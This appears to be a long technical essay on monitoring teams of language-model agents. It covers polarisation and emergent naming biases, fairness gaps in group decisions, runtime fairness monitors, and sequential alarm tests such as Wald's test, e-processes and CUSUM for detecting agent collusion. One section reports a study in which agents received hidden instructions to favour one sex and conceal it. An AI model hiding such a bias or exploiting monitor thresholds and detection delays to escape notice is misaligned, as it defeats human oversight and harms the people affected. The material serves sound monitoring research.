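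Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of opinion change to the first set of discussions. For three of the six language models, the best fit was an anchoring rule, in which each agent moves to a weighted average of its original stance and the views it hears. This rule minimises the cost in Jiang and colleagues' formula. The best fit for Claude Sonnet 5 was a model with a pull towards the nearer pole, and for Gemini 3.7 Flash it was one in which all agents drift to the same point. On a second topic, a four-day working week, the best-fitting type changed for both of these language models, so an operator can't assume that a fit from one topic will hold on another. The ranking of the language models by final spread was more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the topics.

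Selective attention can keep camps apart. When agents could choose whom to listen to, GPT-4.1's agents ignored peers whose stances were, on average, 0.49 further from their own than those of the peers they heard, and the final spread rose from 0.34 to 0.44. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents showed no such preference and still converged.

With the original ten personas, the spread was clearly wider at the end of discussion than at the start in only one case, when GPT-4.1's agents received group labels linked to their stances. The spread reached 0.58, which the researchers describe as outright polarisation. But the same personas had reached 0.60 with no labels or discussion, so without a control run that includes the labels, it is hard to know how much the groups' interaction contributed. When all agents started from a neutral position, no population divided.

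An alarm can use the difference in the index between the team and matched runs without messages as its score. If the index rises by 0.2 in both, discussion has added nothing. The published control also stopped agents from writing statements, so it can't separate the effect of hearing others from that of arguing one's own case. A tighter control would let each agent write statements that no other agent reads.

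### Division that comes from the instructions

Personas can divide agents before they interact. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built 500 agents from real respondents' answers to an American election survey and placed them on a simulated version of Twitter for 5,000 steps, repeating each setting with ten random seeds. When agents had full personas, almost none followed a member of the other party.

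The researchers then left the platform unchanged but removed the personas' lists of loved and hated people and groups, and their statements of party identity. The E-I index moved from complete segregation towards almost full integration, even though the agents still had political leanings and concerns. Removing the same statements only from the public profiles that other agents saw had little effect, so the division depended mainly on each agent's private instructions.

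In a questionnaire given before the simulation, the gap between agents' warmth towards their own party and towards the other was already 15 points wider than in the survey answers behind their personas. All the Democratic agents described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the Republican agents described Democrats the same way. An operator can easily ask such questions before a team starts work. If the answers are already far apart, a high index later is weak evidence that the discussion polarised the agents.

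Chen and colleagues studied how a few agents with fixed extreme views affect a population. In most tests they planted five among 104 agents, and averaged the results over three random seeds. In an election scenario, average support for an outsider candidate rose from 3.0 to about 6 on a seven-point scale in populations of agents running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. Averaged over six questions, these populations moved about 2.8 points towards the extremists' answers, while the Claude Sonnet 4.6 population moved 0.9.

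The bimodality coefficient was between 0.65 and 0.70 for the first three models and 0.54 for Claude. Chen and colleagues interpret the higher values as polarisation, although they note that most agents moved towards one pole while a minority stayed nearer the centre. This pattern is closer to a population becoming extreme together than to one splitting into hostile camps.

The cause of the shift is also uncertain. The opinion tests compare the final answers with a single survey taken before any interaction, and no population discussed the subject without extremists. In a financial-crisis scenario, the average shift was 2.80 points with one extremist and 2.83 with ten. A single extremist may be enough to move everyone, or the scenario may alarm agents regardless of who else is present. Only runs without extremists could rule out the second explanation.

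Chen and colleagues added five agents that always defected to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or exploit the other. With GPT-5.5, cooperation fell from 95.4% to 83.0%. If every agent played equally often, the five defectors would by themselves lower the rate to about 90.8%, and the remaining fall of nearly eight points would come from a change in how the ordinary agents played.

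### A shared preference that no agent starts with

Some biases arise only when agents interact, so control runs on isolated agents cannot detect them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents play a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five games and was not told that it belonged to a population. With three of the four models tested, the agents agreed on a single name by the fifteenth round.

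Over many populations, some names won much more often than others, although all were equally useful and should have won about equally often. This happened even with Llama-2-70b-Chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose agents showed no significant preference among the ten names when they had no memory.

The researchers traced the cause in games with only two names. In one example, first choices showed no significant preference (p = 0.11). After a successful first game, agents repeated the name 99.4% of the time, and after a failure they switched 97.3% of the time, so the second game was still balanced. The preference appeared in the third game. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M with a probability of 0.848. Without a preference between the names, it would have chosen Q with the same probability when the two were swapped throughout its memory, but that probability was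 0.451. Agents then succeeded more often with the favoured name, which gave them more reason to use it.

A polarisation index would never flag this outcome, since every population ends in full agreement. It can be detected only by comparing repeated populations. If ten independent groups each chose between two equally good names by chance, all ten would choose the same name only about once in 512 times. An operator can also repeat the test of exchanged memories by giving an agent two histories that differ only in their labels and comparing its choices. When the labels stand for groups of people, the same mechanism could lead to unequal treatment.

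Ashery and colleagues also planted agents that always used the losing name. When there were enough of them, the whole population switched to that name, though overturning a favoured name took a larger minority. Such a switch can be abrupt, so an operator would want warning that a team is becoming easier for a minority to sway.

### Early-warning signs

The usual warning signs come from the study of systems that recover from small disturbances. As such a system approaches a tipping point, it recovers more slowly. Suppose the gap between two groups of agents shifts a little at random in each round, and discussion then removes a fixed share of the gap. If r is the share that remains and v is the variance of the random shifts,

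variance of the gap = v / (1 − r²)

lag-1 autocorrelation = r

*Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) defines lag-1 autocorrelation as the correlation between values one step apart. If discussion removes half the gap between groups in every round, the gap's autocorrelation is 0.5 and its variance is 1.33v, where v is the variance of the random change added each round. If discussion removes only a tenth, the autocorrelation is 0.9 and the variance is 5.26v. The average gap may still be zero, so autocorrelation and variance can both rise before the groups have moved apart.

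They can also appear too late. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, analyse a system in which the observed quantity mixes the part that is about to tip with a part that remains stable. If d is the distance to the tipping point, the observed variance has the form

A / √d + B

where B comes from the stable part. Suppose an alarm requires a rise of 50%. If B is zero, the alarm comes when the system has covered 56% of the distance. If B is at first ten times as large as the other term, it comes only after 98%. An operator who averages variance over many topics could hide a growing division on one of them in this way, so it is better to track each topic separately.

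*Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Watson, 2019) describes systems whose variance and autocorrelation fall, rather than rise, before a shift, because the forces that hold them in place strengthen. In *Virality detection and control strategies in rumor models* (2025), autocorrelation rises near the point at which a rumour takes off, but it is also high when the system is barely changing. Agents that repeat the same views in every round could therefore raise a false alarm.

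The signs are also useful only if the underlying pressure changes slowly compared with the system's recovery, and if there are enough observations to estimate a variance along the way. Language-model populations may not meet either condition. In an epidemic scenario that Chen and colleagues tested, over 96% of the final shift in opinion occurred in the first round, so there was no gradual approach in which a warning could have built up.

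*Early warning signals* (2013), a review centred on ecology, treats the choice of system as the first problem, since some systems shift without an early warning signal. None of these studies of language-model agents tests whether their populations show such signals before a shift. A rise in variance or autocorrelation is therefore a reason to examine a team more closely, but a team may also shift without either rising first.

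### Errors in measured stances

All these indices depend on how accurately the operator measures stances. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues used a questionnaire and averaged six answers, which reduces random error, but someone has to question the agents. Jiang and colleagues instead used a fine-tuned language model, RoBERTa, to convert each agent's text into a number. This method suits live monitoring because it needs only the agents' messages, but the model can score them wrongly.

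Classifier errors can create a false division of opinion and hide real segregation. Suppose all ten agents are at +2 and the classifier places one of them at −2. The measured variance rises from 0 to 1.44, and the bimodality coefficient is 0.77, well above the cut-off, although nobody disagrees. If every tie is within a camp but the classifier assigns 10% of agents to the wrong camp at random, about 18% of ties appear to cross between camps, and the E-I index is about −0.64 instead of −1. The operator should check a sample of messages by hand, and repeat the check after changing the agents' model, since a new model may express the same view differently.

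Asking agents directly can influence their answers. When Bin Tareaf questioned agents privately, he at first reminded each one of its previous answer and of the average view in the posts it had seen. When he removed the reminders, agents gave more extreme answers, and 7 of 36 effects changed direction. He also included a neutral topic to detect agents that answer every question more extremely. The spread of answers on that topic was unrelated to extremity on the political topics in his main model, but strongly linked to it in the model he used for replication. A higher score from the replication model could therefore partly reflect a tendency to give extreme answers on any topic.

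### Few runs and unknown false-alarm rates

Most of these experiments used few repetitions. Chen and colleagues averaged results over three seeds, and Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues used three to five runs per setting. Bin Tareaf points out that with five pairs of runs, a common significance test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, can't give a p-value below 0.0625, however large the effect. He used eight seeds for his main experiments, and five effects of at least moderate size still changed direction when he expanded from two political topics to six. An alarm tuned on one topic and a few runs could similarly fail on other topics.

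None of these studies reports a false-alarm rate for a polarisation index used as a live alarm. They compare average results between conditions. The 0.555 cut-off for the bimodality coefficient is the coefficient's value for a uniform distribution, so it has no fixed false-positive rate for a particular team.

An operator would have to estimate that rate from reference runs, and a handful is too few. If the threshold is the highest score among five innocent runs, the next innocent run has about a one-in-six chance of exceeding it. Lowering that chance to 5% takes 19 runs, and 1% takes 99. These figures assume one score per run, but a monitor that checks after every round has more chances to raise a false alarm.

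## Monitoring group decisions for unfair outcomes

Agents that agree on every case can still treat one group of people worse than another, and a polarisation index would not reveal it. To detect unequal treatment, an operator has to compare the team's decisions across groups. Several measures exist for this, and a team can satisfy one while failing another.

### Measures of fairness

Suppose a team of agents decides on loan applications from the east and west of a town. Demographic parity holds if the team approves the same share of applicants from each side. Equal opportunity holds if, among applicants who would repay, the team approves the same share from each side. Equalised odds requires equal opportunity and the same condition among applicants who would default. For each measure, the score is the gap between the two sides.

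| Measure | What must be equal on both sides | When a lender can calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants approved | At once |
| Equal opportunity | Share approved among those who would repay | After the loans fall due, with an estimate for refused applicants |
| Equalised odds | Share approved among those who would repay, and among those who would default | After the loans fall due, with an estimate for refused applicants |
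| Precision parity | Share of approved applicants who repay | After the loans fall due |

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that machine-learning research usually assumes that the true outcome becomes known whatever the lender decides. But a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. One solution is to approve a random one in twenty of the applicants the lender would otherwise refuse, and count each as twenty people. Some of them will default, and the results still arrive months late. Demographic parity doesn't depend on repayment, so it is the practical choice for a live alarm, with equal opportunity as a slower check.

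The measures conflict when the groups differ in how many people would repay. Suppose 100 people apply from each side, of whom 80 in the east and 60 in the west would repay. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those people. It satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds, but its approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. To achieve demographic parity, it could approve 70 people from each side, but it would then have to refuse 10 people in the east who would repay and approve 10 in the west who would default.

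A lender that cannot predict repayment perfectly faces another conflict, between equalised odds and precision parity. Suppose that in both the east and the west of town, it approves 90% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default. This satisfies equalised odds. But 4 of its 76 borrowers in the east default (5%), compared with 8 of 62 in the west (13%), so it fails precision parity.

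The operator has to choose a measure of fairness before setting an alarm. A gap in approvals between groups is a reason to investigate, because it can come from unequal treatment or from a real difference in repayment.

### How many decisions it takes to detect a gap

A gap can also arise by chance. If a team approves a share p of n applicants in each of two groups, A and B, the 95% margin of error for the gap is approximately

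margin = 1.96 × √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B]

Suppose the team approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other, a gap of 10 points. With 50 applicants in each group, the margin of error is 19 points, so the true gap could be from 29 points in favour of the first group to 9 points in favour of the second. With 200 in each group, the margin is just under 10 points, and the interval only just excludes zero.

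The next table assumes that these are the team's true long-run approval rates and that an alarm sounds when the interval excludes zero.

| Applicants in each group | Margin of error | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±19 points | 17% |
| 200 | ±10 points | 52% |
| 385 | ±7 points | 80% |
| 800 | ±5 points | 98% |

A lender with 50 applicants a week from each group would need almost eight weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of applicants needed, so detecting a 5-point gap with the same reliability takes about 1,560 applicants in each group.

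Measuring the step where the gap arises can save much of this time. In the earlier loan example, the gap was in the marketing agent's offers, not in the approval rates. If each of the 100 weekly offers had been equally likely to go to either side, the west would have received between 40 and 60 in about 95% of weeks, so its 30 offers in the third week would have raised an alarm.

### Debates between language models

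The same calculation helps judge published evidence that discussion between agents makes decisions less fair. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, tested 20 systems built from ten language models. Most of the systems combined three different models. Twelve systems predicted from a personal profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other eight predicted whether a customer of a German bank was a high credit risk. The researchers compared results for men and women.

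The agents debated in one of two ways. In Memory, every agent saw the others' answers and suggested changes. In Collective Refinement, every agent first drafted an answer alone, then revised it after reading the other drafts. A debate ended when all the agents agreed or after five rounds. In the rare cases without agreement, the last agent's answer counted.

The table lists accuracy gaps for three of the income systems. An accuracy gap is the difference between the share of men and the share of women whose income the system predicted correctly.

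| Models and their own gaps | Gap with Memory | Gap with Collective Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (0.109), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.108), Mistral Nemo (0.115) | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.095), GPT-4.1 Mini (0.108), GPT-4.1 (0.109) | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1 (0.109), Grok 4 (0.158), Claude Sonnet 4 (0.080) | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The team's gap was larger than any of its models' gaps in the top row and smaller than all of them in the middle row.

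Madigan and colleagues then calculated how much each team's gap differed from each member's, as a proportion of the member's gap. On the income data, the median change was −3% for the accuracy gap, −29% for equalised odds and +6% for the precision gap. The changes had a long tail of increases, and at the 99th percentile the accuracy gap more than doubled and the precision gap grew about tenfold.

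Small denominators explain much of that tail. The largest rise in the precision gap was in the team of GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose gap of 0.256 was about eleven times Grok 4's own gap of 0.023. But Claude's own gap was 0.277, so the team's gap was within the range of its members' gaps. The largest rise in the accuracy gap has a similar explanation. GPT-4o Mini had a gap of 0.052 and its team had one of 0.121, but another member, GPT-4.1 Nano, had a gap of 0.142.

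A stricter test of amplification is whether a team's gap exceeds every member's. On the income data, the team's accuracy gap was larger than every member's in 3 of 21 results and smaller than every member's in 6.

### How much of the increase could be chance

Madigan and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but we can roughly estimate the margin of error from the income test's sample size of 488 people. If a third of them were women and the models were right about 80% of the time, the accuracy gap between women and men has a margin of error of about ±0.075.

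Part of that error cancels out in a comparison between a team and one of its members, because both judged the same people. How much cancels out depends on how often one was right and the other wrong. If that happened for 10% of the people, the difference between their gaps would have a margin of about ±0.06. The rise from 0.115, the largest gap of any member, to 0.133 in the top row of the table is well within this margin. If one sex made up a third of the sample, three more wrong answers about people of that sex would be enough to produce this rise.

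The rise from 0.052 to 0.121 is slightly larger than the margin. But the income data provide more than 60 comparisons between a team and a member, so a few should exceed the margin by chance.

Precision gaps are even less reliable, because they depend only on people whom a model predicted to earn over $50,000. If a model made this prediction for 20 women and 110 men, and 70% of the predictions were right, the margin of error would be about ±0.22. Grok 4's very small gap, from which the elevenfold increase was calculated, could then easily have been due to chance.

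The same problem affects the credit data. With 763 customers, even a model that was equally accurate for both sexes would show an average accuracy gap of about 0.03 by chance. The individual models' gaps ranged from 0.006 to 0.075. GPT-4o Mini had the smallest gap, and one of its teams had a gap of 0.044, which is about seven times as large but less than four percentage points higher. The paper's reported percentiles for the credit data also disagree with its full results, which contain larger proportional increases than the percentiles allow.

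Sampling error and small denominators could therefore account for most of the tail, and perhaps all of it, but the study does not rule out real amplification. Under the same assumptions as before, a reliable test for a rise of 0.02 in the accuracy gap would need about 9,000 people. The study used 1% of the 48,841 people in the income dataset.

An accuracy gap is also a doubtful measure of unfairness. Suppose 10% of women and 30% of men earn more than $50,000. A program that predicts nobody earns that much would be correct for 90% of the women and 70% of the men. Its accuracy gap would be 0.20, although it gives everyone the same answer.

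The study still supports testing the whole team, since a team's gap was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than its members' gaps and could not have been predicted from their separate results. To measure the effect of discussion, an operator could have the same models vote without talking and compare that gap with the one after a debate. The difference is better stated in percentage points than as a ratio. The operator also needs to check how a published gap was calculated. Madigan and colleagues define the equalised-odds gap as the sum of two differences, but the figures in their tables equal the larger of the two.

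### Favor Bias Strength

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a bias and measured how far it spread. Their systems predicted which students would fail a course. Some agents had a hidden instruction to lean towards a pass for borderline students of one sex and not to mention this in their output.

The researchers compared each biased run with a clean run of the same system. Let b be the share of a group predicted to fail in the clean run and r the share in the biased run. If f is the favoured group and o is the other group, Favor Bias Strength is

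FBS = (b_f − r_f) + (r_o − b_o)

Suppose a clean system predicts failure for 30% of women and 35% of men. After an instruction to favour women, it predicts failure for 20% of women and 38% of men. The first term is 0.10 and the second is 0.03, so FBS is 0.13. This is also the increase in the demographic-parity gap, from 5 points to 18. The 5-point gap in the clean run doesn't count towards the score. The two terms show whether the system became more lenient towards one group or harsher towards the other.

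Wu and colleagues used five language models, two sets of student records and three designs:

- In the simplest design, one agent makes the prediction.
- In the second, another agent first writes a summary of patterns in the data for the predicting agent.
- The third also has a conventional statistical model and a judge. If the predicting agent and the statistical model agree on pass or fail, the system uses the statistical model's prediction. If they disagree, the judge decides.

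Only the language-model agents could receive the hidden instruction. The table compares the sum of the effects of biasing each one alone with the effect of biasing all three at once. It covers the third design, the records from a mathematics course, and the instruction to favour women.

| Model | Sum of the three separate effects | All three agents biased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
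| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

The paper's main claim is that agents with the same bias can produce more bias together than the sum of their separate effects. Gemini 3's combined effect clearly exceeded the sum, at almost twice its size. GPT-5.4's also exceeded the sum, but by less than the uncertainty in the figures, and the other three models' effects fell below it. On records from a Portuguese-language course, no model exceeded the sum by a clear margin. In the second design, the combined effect was usually larger than either separate effect but smaller than their sum on the mathematics data for most models. For Gemini 3, it was 0.497, compared with a sum of 0.704.

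The third design suggests how the excess can arise. If only the predicting agent is biased, its biased predictions often conflict with the statistical model, and an unbiased judge can overrule them. If only the judge is biased, it decides few cases, because the other two usually agree. When both are biased, the predicting agent creates more disagreements and the judge settles them in favour of the same group. The statistical model therefore works well against a single biased agent, but offers less protection when the same faulty instruction reaches the whole team. Adding the model and the judge cut the average effect of biasing the predicting agent by 74%.

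These results come from small samples. The mathematics test had 79 students, so changing the predictions for about four of them can produce an FBS of 0.10. The direction of the bias also mattered, so an operator should test both directions. In the single-agent design, the instruction to favour women had the larger effect on the mathematics data with all five models, and the instruction to favour men had the larger effect on the Portuguese data.

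FBS requires a clean run for comparison, which a live system doesn't provide. An operator could obtain one by replaying a sample of recent cases through a copy of the team with verified instructions. A score well above zero would suggest that something had changed the live agents' instructions or messages. A bias the model learned in training would affect both teams and largely cancel out, so FBS can't replace a direct measure of the gap.

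### Running estimates from a live system

A runtime fairness monitor updates its estimate of the gap in outcomes between groups after every decision. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that give this estimate as a range, which narrows as decisions accumulate. In the paper's tests on simulated bank lending and college admissions, each update took less than a millisecond.

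In the simplest case, each group has a fixed chance of approval. The monitor keeps a running average for each group and adds a margin. Cano and colleagues give this margin for one group after t applicants:

ε = √[ln(2/δ) / (2t)]

Here δ is the accepted chance of error. To get a 95% interval for the gap, an operator can set δ to 0.025 for each group and add the two margins. With 200 applicants in each group, the gap has a margin of 21 points, compared with 10 in the earlier calculation. The interval is wider because its guarantee holds for any approval rate and any sample size. An interval that has to remain valid under continuous checking is wider still, at about 43 points by their formula.

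Decisions in a real system often depend on one another, so Henzinger and colleagues model the system as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. In their lending example, an applicant from a particular group arrives with a credit score, the bank approves or refuses the loan, and the next applicant arrives. The monitor has no access to the bank's criteria, but Henzinger and colleagues assume that these stay the same.

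If the monitor can see every state, it can estimate the chance of approval for each kind of applicant by counting. If the credit scores are hidden, the estimate requires two more assumptions. The first is stationarity, which means the chance of finding the system in any given state stays the same from the start of monitoring. This is reasonable for a system that has already run for a long time under the same conditions. The second is a limit on the mixing time, which is roughly how long the system's starting state continues to affect its later states.

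An example adapted from Cano and colleagues shows why the mixing time matters. Suppose a system rarely switches between two reviewing agents, one that approves 90% of applicants and one that approves 10%. In the long run, the system approves half of all applicants. After 500 decisions by the lenient agent, a monitor that treated decisions as independent could estimate the long-run rate at about 90% with high confidence. The version for hidden states widens its margin to avoid this error. For a simple approval rate and a mixing time of τ, it needs 9τ times as many decisions for the same precision, or 90 times as many if τ is 10.

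A system can also be fair on average across many runs but unfair in every run. Suppose it picks one of the two reviewing agents at random on the first day and uses that agent forever. The expected approval rate is 50%, but the rate in any one run is about 90% or 10%. In the loan example, chance in the first week similarly determines which side of town loses its offers. Ashery and colleagues' naming game also produced a shared preference that no agent had at the start. Henzinger and colleagues therefore define fairness by the long-run average of the run being observed.

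### What a monitor can promise about the future

Cano and colleagues distinguish between what has happened in a run and what would happen if it continued forever. A monitor can calculate the gap in decisions so far just by counting them, but it needs assumptions about how the system will behave to determine the gap over an infinite run.

The proof uses a counterexample. One process produces zeros for the first k steps and ones after that, so its long-run average is 1. Another produces zeros forever, so its long-run average is 0. The two records are identical through step k, so no monitor can tell them apart until then, and k can be as large as we like. Similarly, a lending team could approve equal shares of both groups for its first million applicants and then stop lending to one of them. A clean record is therefore evidence about past decisions, and extending it to future ones requires a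 reason to expect the system to stay the same.

There is often no such reason with teams of learning agents, because their past decisions change their later ones. The monitor can allow for this if the operator knows the rule that governs the change. Cano and colleagues describe a method for systems in which each outcome raises or lowers the chance of the next approval by a known amount. The monitor subtracts the accumulated change from each outcome, estimates the original chance of approval, and adds the change back to get the current one. This could work for a simple programmed rule, but an operator would rarely know how a message changes a language model's next decision.

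A running average is also slow to reflect a new bias, because after t decisions, one more can move it by at most 1/t. Suppose a team has approved 500 of 1,000 applicants from one group, and its approval rate then falls to 30%. After another 100 applicants, the average over the whole record is still 48%. The average over only the latest 100 is 30%, but its margin of error is about 9 percentage points. The operator can track both, using the short-term average to detect sudden changes and the long-term average to detect small, persistent gaps.

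### Small groups and missing labels

The size of the smaller group largely determines how precisely an operator can measure a gap between groups. If 360 applicants belong to one group and 40 to the other, and their approval rates are 60% and 50%, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of 16 points. With 200 applicants in each group, the margin would be 10 points. Adding applicants to the larger group would hardly help, because the margin can't fall below about 15 points while the smaller group has 40 people.

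Combining characteristics makes the groups even smaller. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands form 30 subgroups, which would average about 13 people each with 400 applicants. If each subgroup's test had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 79%.

But checking only the broad groups can miss serious differences between subgroups. Suppose a team approves 70% of women from the east and men from the west, but only 30% of men from the east and women from the west. If all four subgroups are the same size, the approval rate is 50% for each sex and each side of town, so neither comparison shows a gap. To detect such differences, the operator can choose a short list of important subgroups in advance and collect their results over a longer period.

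All these calculations also require knowing who belongs to which group. The monitor for hidden states doesn't remove this requirement, because in Henzinger and colleagues' lending example the applicants' credit scores are hidden but their groups are visible.

A lender without data on ethnicity might estimate it from names or addresses, and errors in those estimates usually make the measured gap between groups too small. Suppose two groups are the same size, the true gap is 10 points, and the estimate puts 20% of each group in the other one. If these errors are unrelated to the decisions, the measured gap is only 6 points. Detecting it with 80% reliability takes about 1,070 applicants in each estimated group, instead of the 385 needed for a 10-point gap. If the errors are related to the decisions, for example because the agents also use addresses, the measured gap could be too large or too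 small.

Asking applicants directly can cause a different error if some don't answer. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from one ethnic group and 50 of 100 from another. Everyone in the first group states their ethnicity, but half of the refused applicants in the second group leave the question blank. Among those who answered, the approval rate is 60% in the first group and 67% in the second, so the second group wrongly appears to have fared better. The operator can check for this by comparing how often the answer is missing among approved and refused applicants. In this example, it is missing for 28% of those refused and none of those approved.

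## Setting alarm thresholds on a continuous stream

A monitor that checks an agent team after every message, or a lender's approvals every week, needs a threshold that accounts for how often it checks and how long it runs.

### Why repeating a fixed test fails

Suppose a monitor tests each hour's records at the 5% level and nothing is wrong. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. After 100 tests, it is over 99%.

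The error grows more slowly if each test uses all the records so far, because successive tests then share most of their data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, reports a simulation with 100 interim checks in which researchers stopped as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05. False positives occurred in 37.6% of the simulated studies.

Cano and colleagues distinguish two guarantees for a monitor. A pointwise guarantee limits the chance of an error at each step, while a uniform guarantee limits the chance of any error over the whole run. A monitor with only a pointwise guarantee will almost surely be wrong at some point in an endless run.

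If every run has the same maximum length, the operator can set the threshold from the highest score in each innocent reference run, as in the search over pairs of agents. Mohsin and Rahman similarly measure false alarms as the share of innocent committee discussions that raise an alarm in any of their four rounds. But this method works only while new runs resemble the reference runs, and Mohsin and Rahman's false-alarm guarantee failed when the agents' prompts were worded differently. The method also doesn't work for a stream with no fixed end.

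### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, keeps a running total of the evidence. Suppose a classifier reads each ten-minute window of a team's messages and either flags it or doesn't. It flags 5% of windows when the team is behaving normally and 20% when some of the agents are colluding. The evidence starts at 1, and after each window the monitor multiplies it by the likelihood ratio for that window's result:

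new evidence = old evidence × likelihood ratio

A flag multiplies the evidence by 0.20/0.05, or 4. A quiet window multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or 0.842.

| Window | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag | 4.0 |
| 2 | Quiet | 3.4 |
| 3 | Quiet | 2.8 |
| 4 | Flag | 11.3 |
| 5 | Quiet | 9.6 |
| 6 | Flag | 38.2 |
| 7 | Quiet | 32.2 |
| 8 | Quiet | 27.1 |
| 9 | Flag | 108.4 |

With a threshold of 100, the monitor raises an alarm in window 9. If the fourth flag had come one window later, the evidence would have reached only 91 and there would have been no alarm yet.

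Wald's test also has a lower threshold, at which it stops and accepts that nothing is wrong. With that threshold at 0.05, the test would clear the team after 18 quiet windows at the start. Stopping there suits a factory inspecting a finished batch of goods, but agents can start colluding after the test has cleared them. A live monitor should therefore ignore the lower threshold and keep running.

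Rose and colleagues note that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average for given error rates, provided the observations are independent and both sets of probabilities are known.

### E-processes

The threshold of 100 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 1%, however long the monitor runs. The evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets everything on each window. In normal operation, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842, which is 1, so the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who makes fair or unfavourable bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 times the starting sum.

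An e-process is any running measure of evidence that is never negative and, if nothing is wrong, has an expected value of at most 1 at whatever moment the operator decides to stop. If an alarm goes off when the e-process reaches 1/α, the probability of a false alarm over the whole run is at most α. The operator can check as often as they like and decide whether to continue based on the results so far.

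The guarantee depends on the 5% rate assumed for normal windows. It still holds if the true rate is lower, because the bets then lose money on average. But if the true rate is 8%, the money grows by about 9% per window on average, and the limit on the false-alarm probability rises from 1% to about 13%. If the true rate is above about 11%, the evidence tends to rise even in normal operation, so a false alarm is certain eventually.

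To be safe, the operator can assume from the start that the classifier flags a higher share of normal windows, such as 8%. Each flag then multiplies the evidence by only 2.5, so the evidence grows more slowly during collusion and a real alarm takes about twice as long.

### CUSUM and detection delay

Detection delay is the time between the start of a failure and the alarm. Wald's test has a long delay if the failure starts late, because the evidence for a failure falls during normal operation. After 100 normal windows, of which the usual five are flagged, the evidence is down to about 0.00008. If the agents then start to collude, the alarm comes more than 100 windows later on average.

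CUSUM (cumulative sum) prevents past normal windows from counting against a new failure. If the evidence has fallen below 1, CUSUM raises it to 1 before the next update. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure instead adds 1 to the evidence before every update, which is equivalent to starting a new test at each window and summing the evidence from all the tests.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) also starts a new test at every step, but gives later tests less weight. The weights add up to 1, so the weighted total is still an e-process.

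In the table, M is the evidence so far, L is the multiplier for the new window and t is the window number. The threshold is 100 in every row.

| Method | New evidence | Guarantee if nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wald's test with no lower threshold | M × L | At most a 1% chance of ever raising an alarm |
| Farran's weighted tests | (M + 1/(t(t + 1))) × L | At most a 1% chance of ever raising an alarm |
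| CUSUM | max(M, 1) × L | At least 100 windows on average before an alarm |
| Shiryaev-Roberts | (M + 1) × L | At least 100 windows on average before an alarm |

The average run length is the average time to a false alarm. CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts will eventually raise a false alarm, however high the threshold, but they detect late failures much sooner than Wald's test. If collusion starts after 1,000 normal windows, the average delay is about 700 windows for Wald's test, 130 with Farran's weights and 30 for CUSUM.

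The guaranteed run length can be far below the actual one. In our example, CUSUM would raise a false alarm about every 1,800 windows, or 12 to 13 days. Shiryaev-Roberts would raise one every 100 to 400 windows, because after a long quiet period two flags in a row are enough to cross the threshold. A fair comparison of their delays would therefore need a higher threshold for Shiryaev-Roberts.

Raising the CUSUM threshold tenfold makes false alarms about ten times rarer and adds about 16 windows to the detection delay. This is a good trade when failures last for days, but a poor one if the harm is over within an hour.

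CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given average run length before a false alarm, but only if the operator knows the exact distribution of the scores before and after the change. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends the method to cases where these distributions are unknown. It defines an e-detector as a running score that, when there is no change, has an expected value at any stopping time of at most the expected number of observations up to that time. Raising the alarm when the score reaches 1,000 therefore guarantees an average of at least 1,000 observations before a false alarm.

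They tested such a detector on the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points. With a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games, or about 12 regular seasons, it detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned. The alarm was useful and false alarms should be rare, but a single example can't establish how well the method works elsewhere.

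### Turning a group statistic into an e-process

Rose and colleagues propose a recipe for turning any group statistic, such as the highest suspicion score in a team, into a sequential test. The monitor scales the statistic to lie between 0 and 1, and then converts it into a multiplier with this formula:

F(p) = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²)

It multiplies the evidence by the result after each round and raises an alarm at 1/α.

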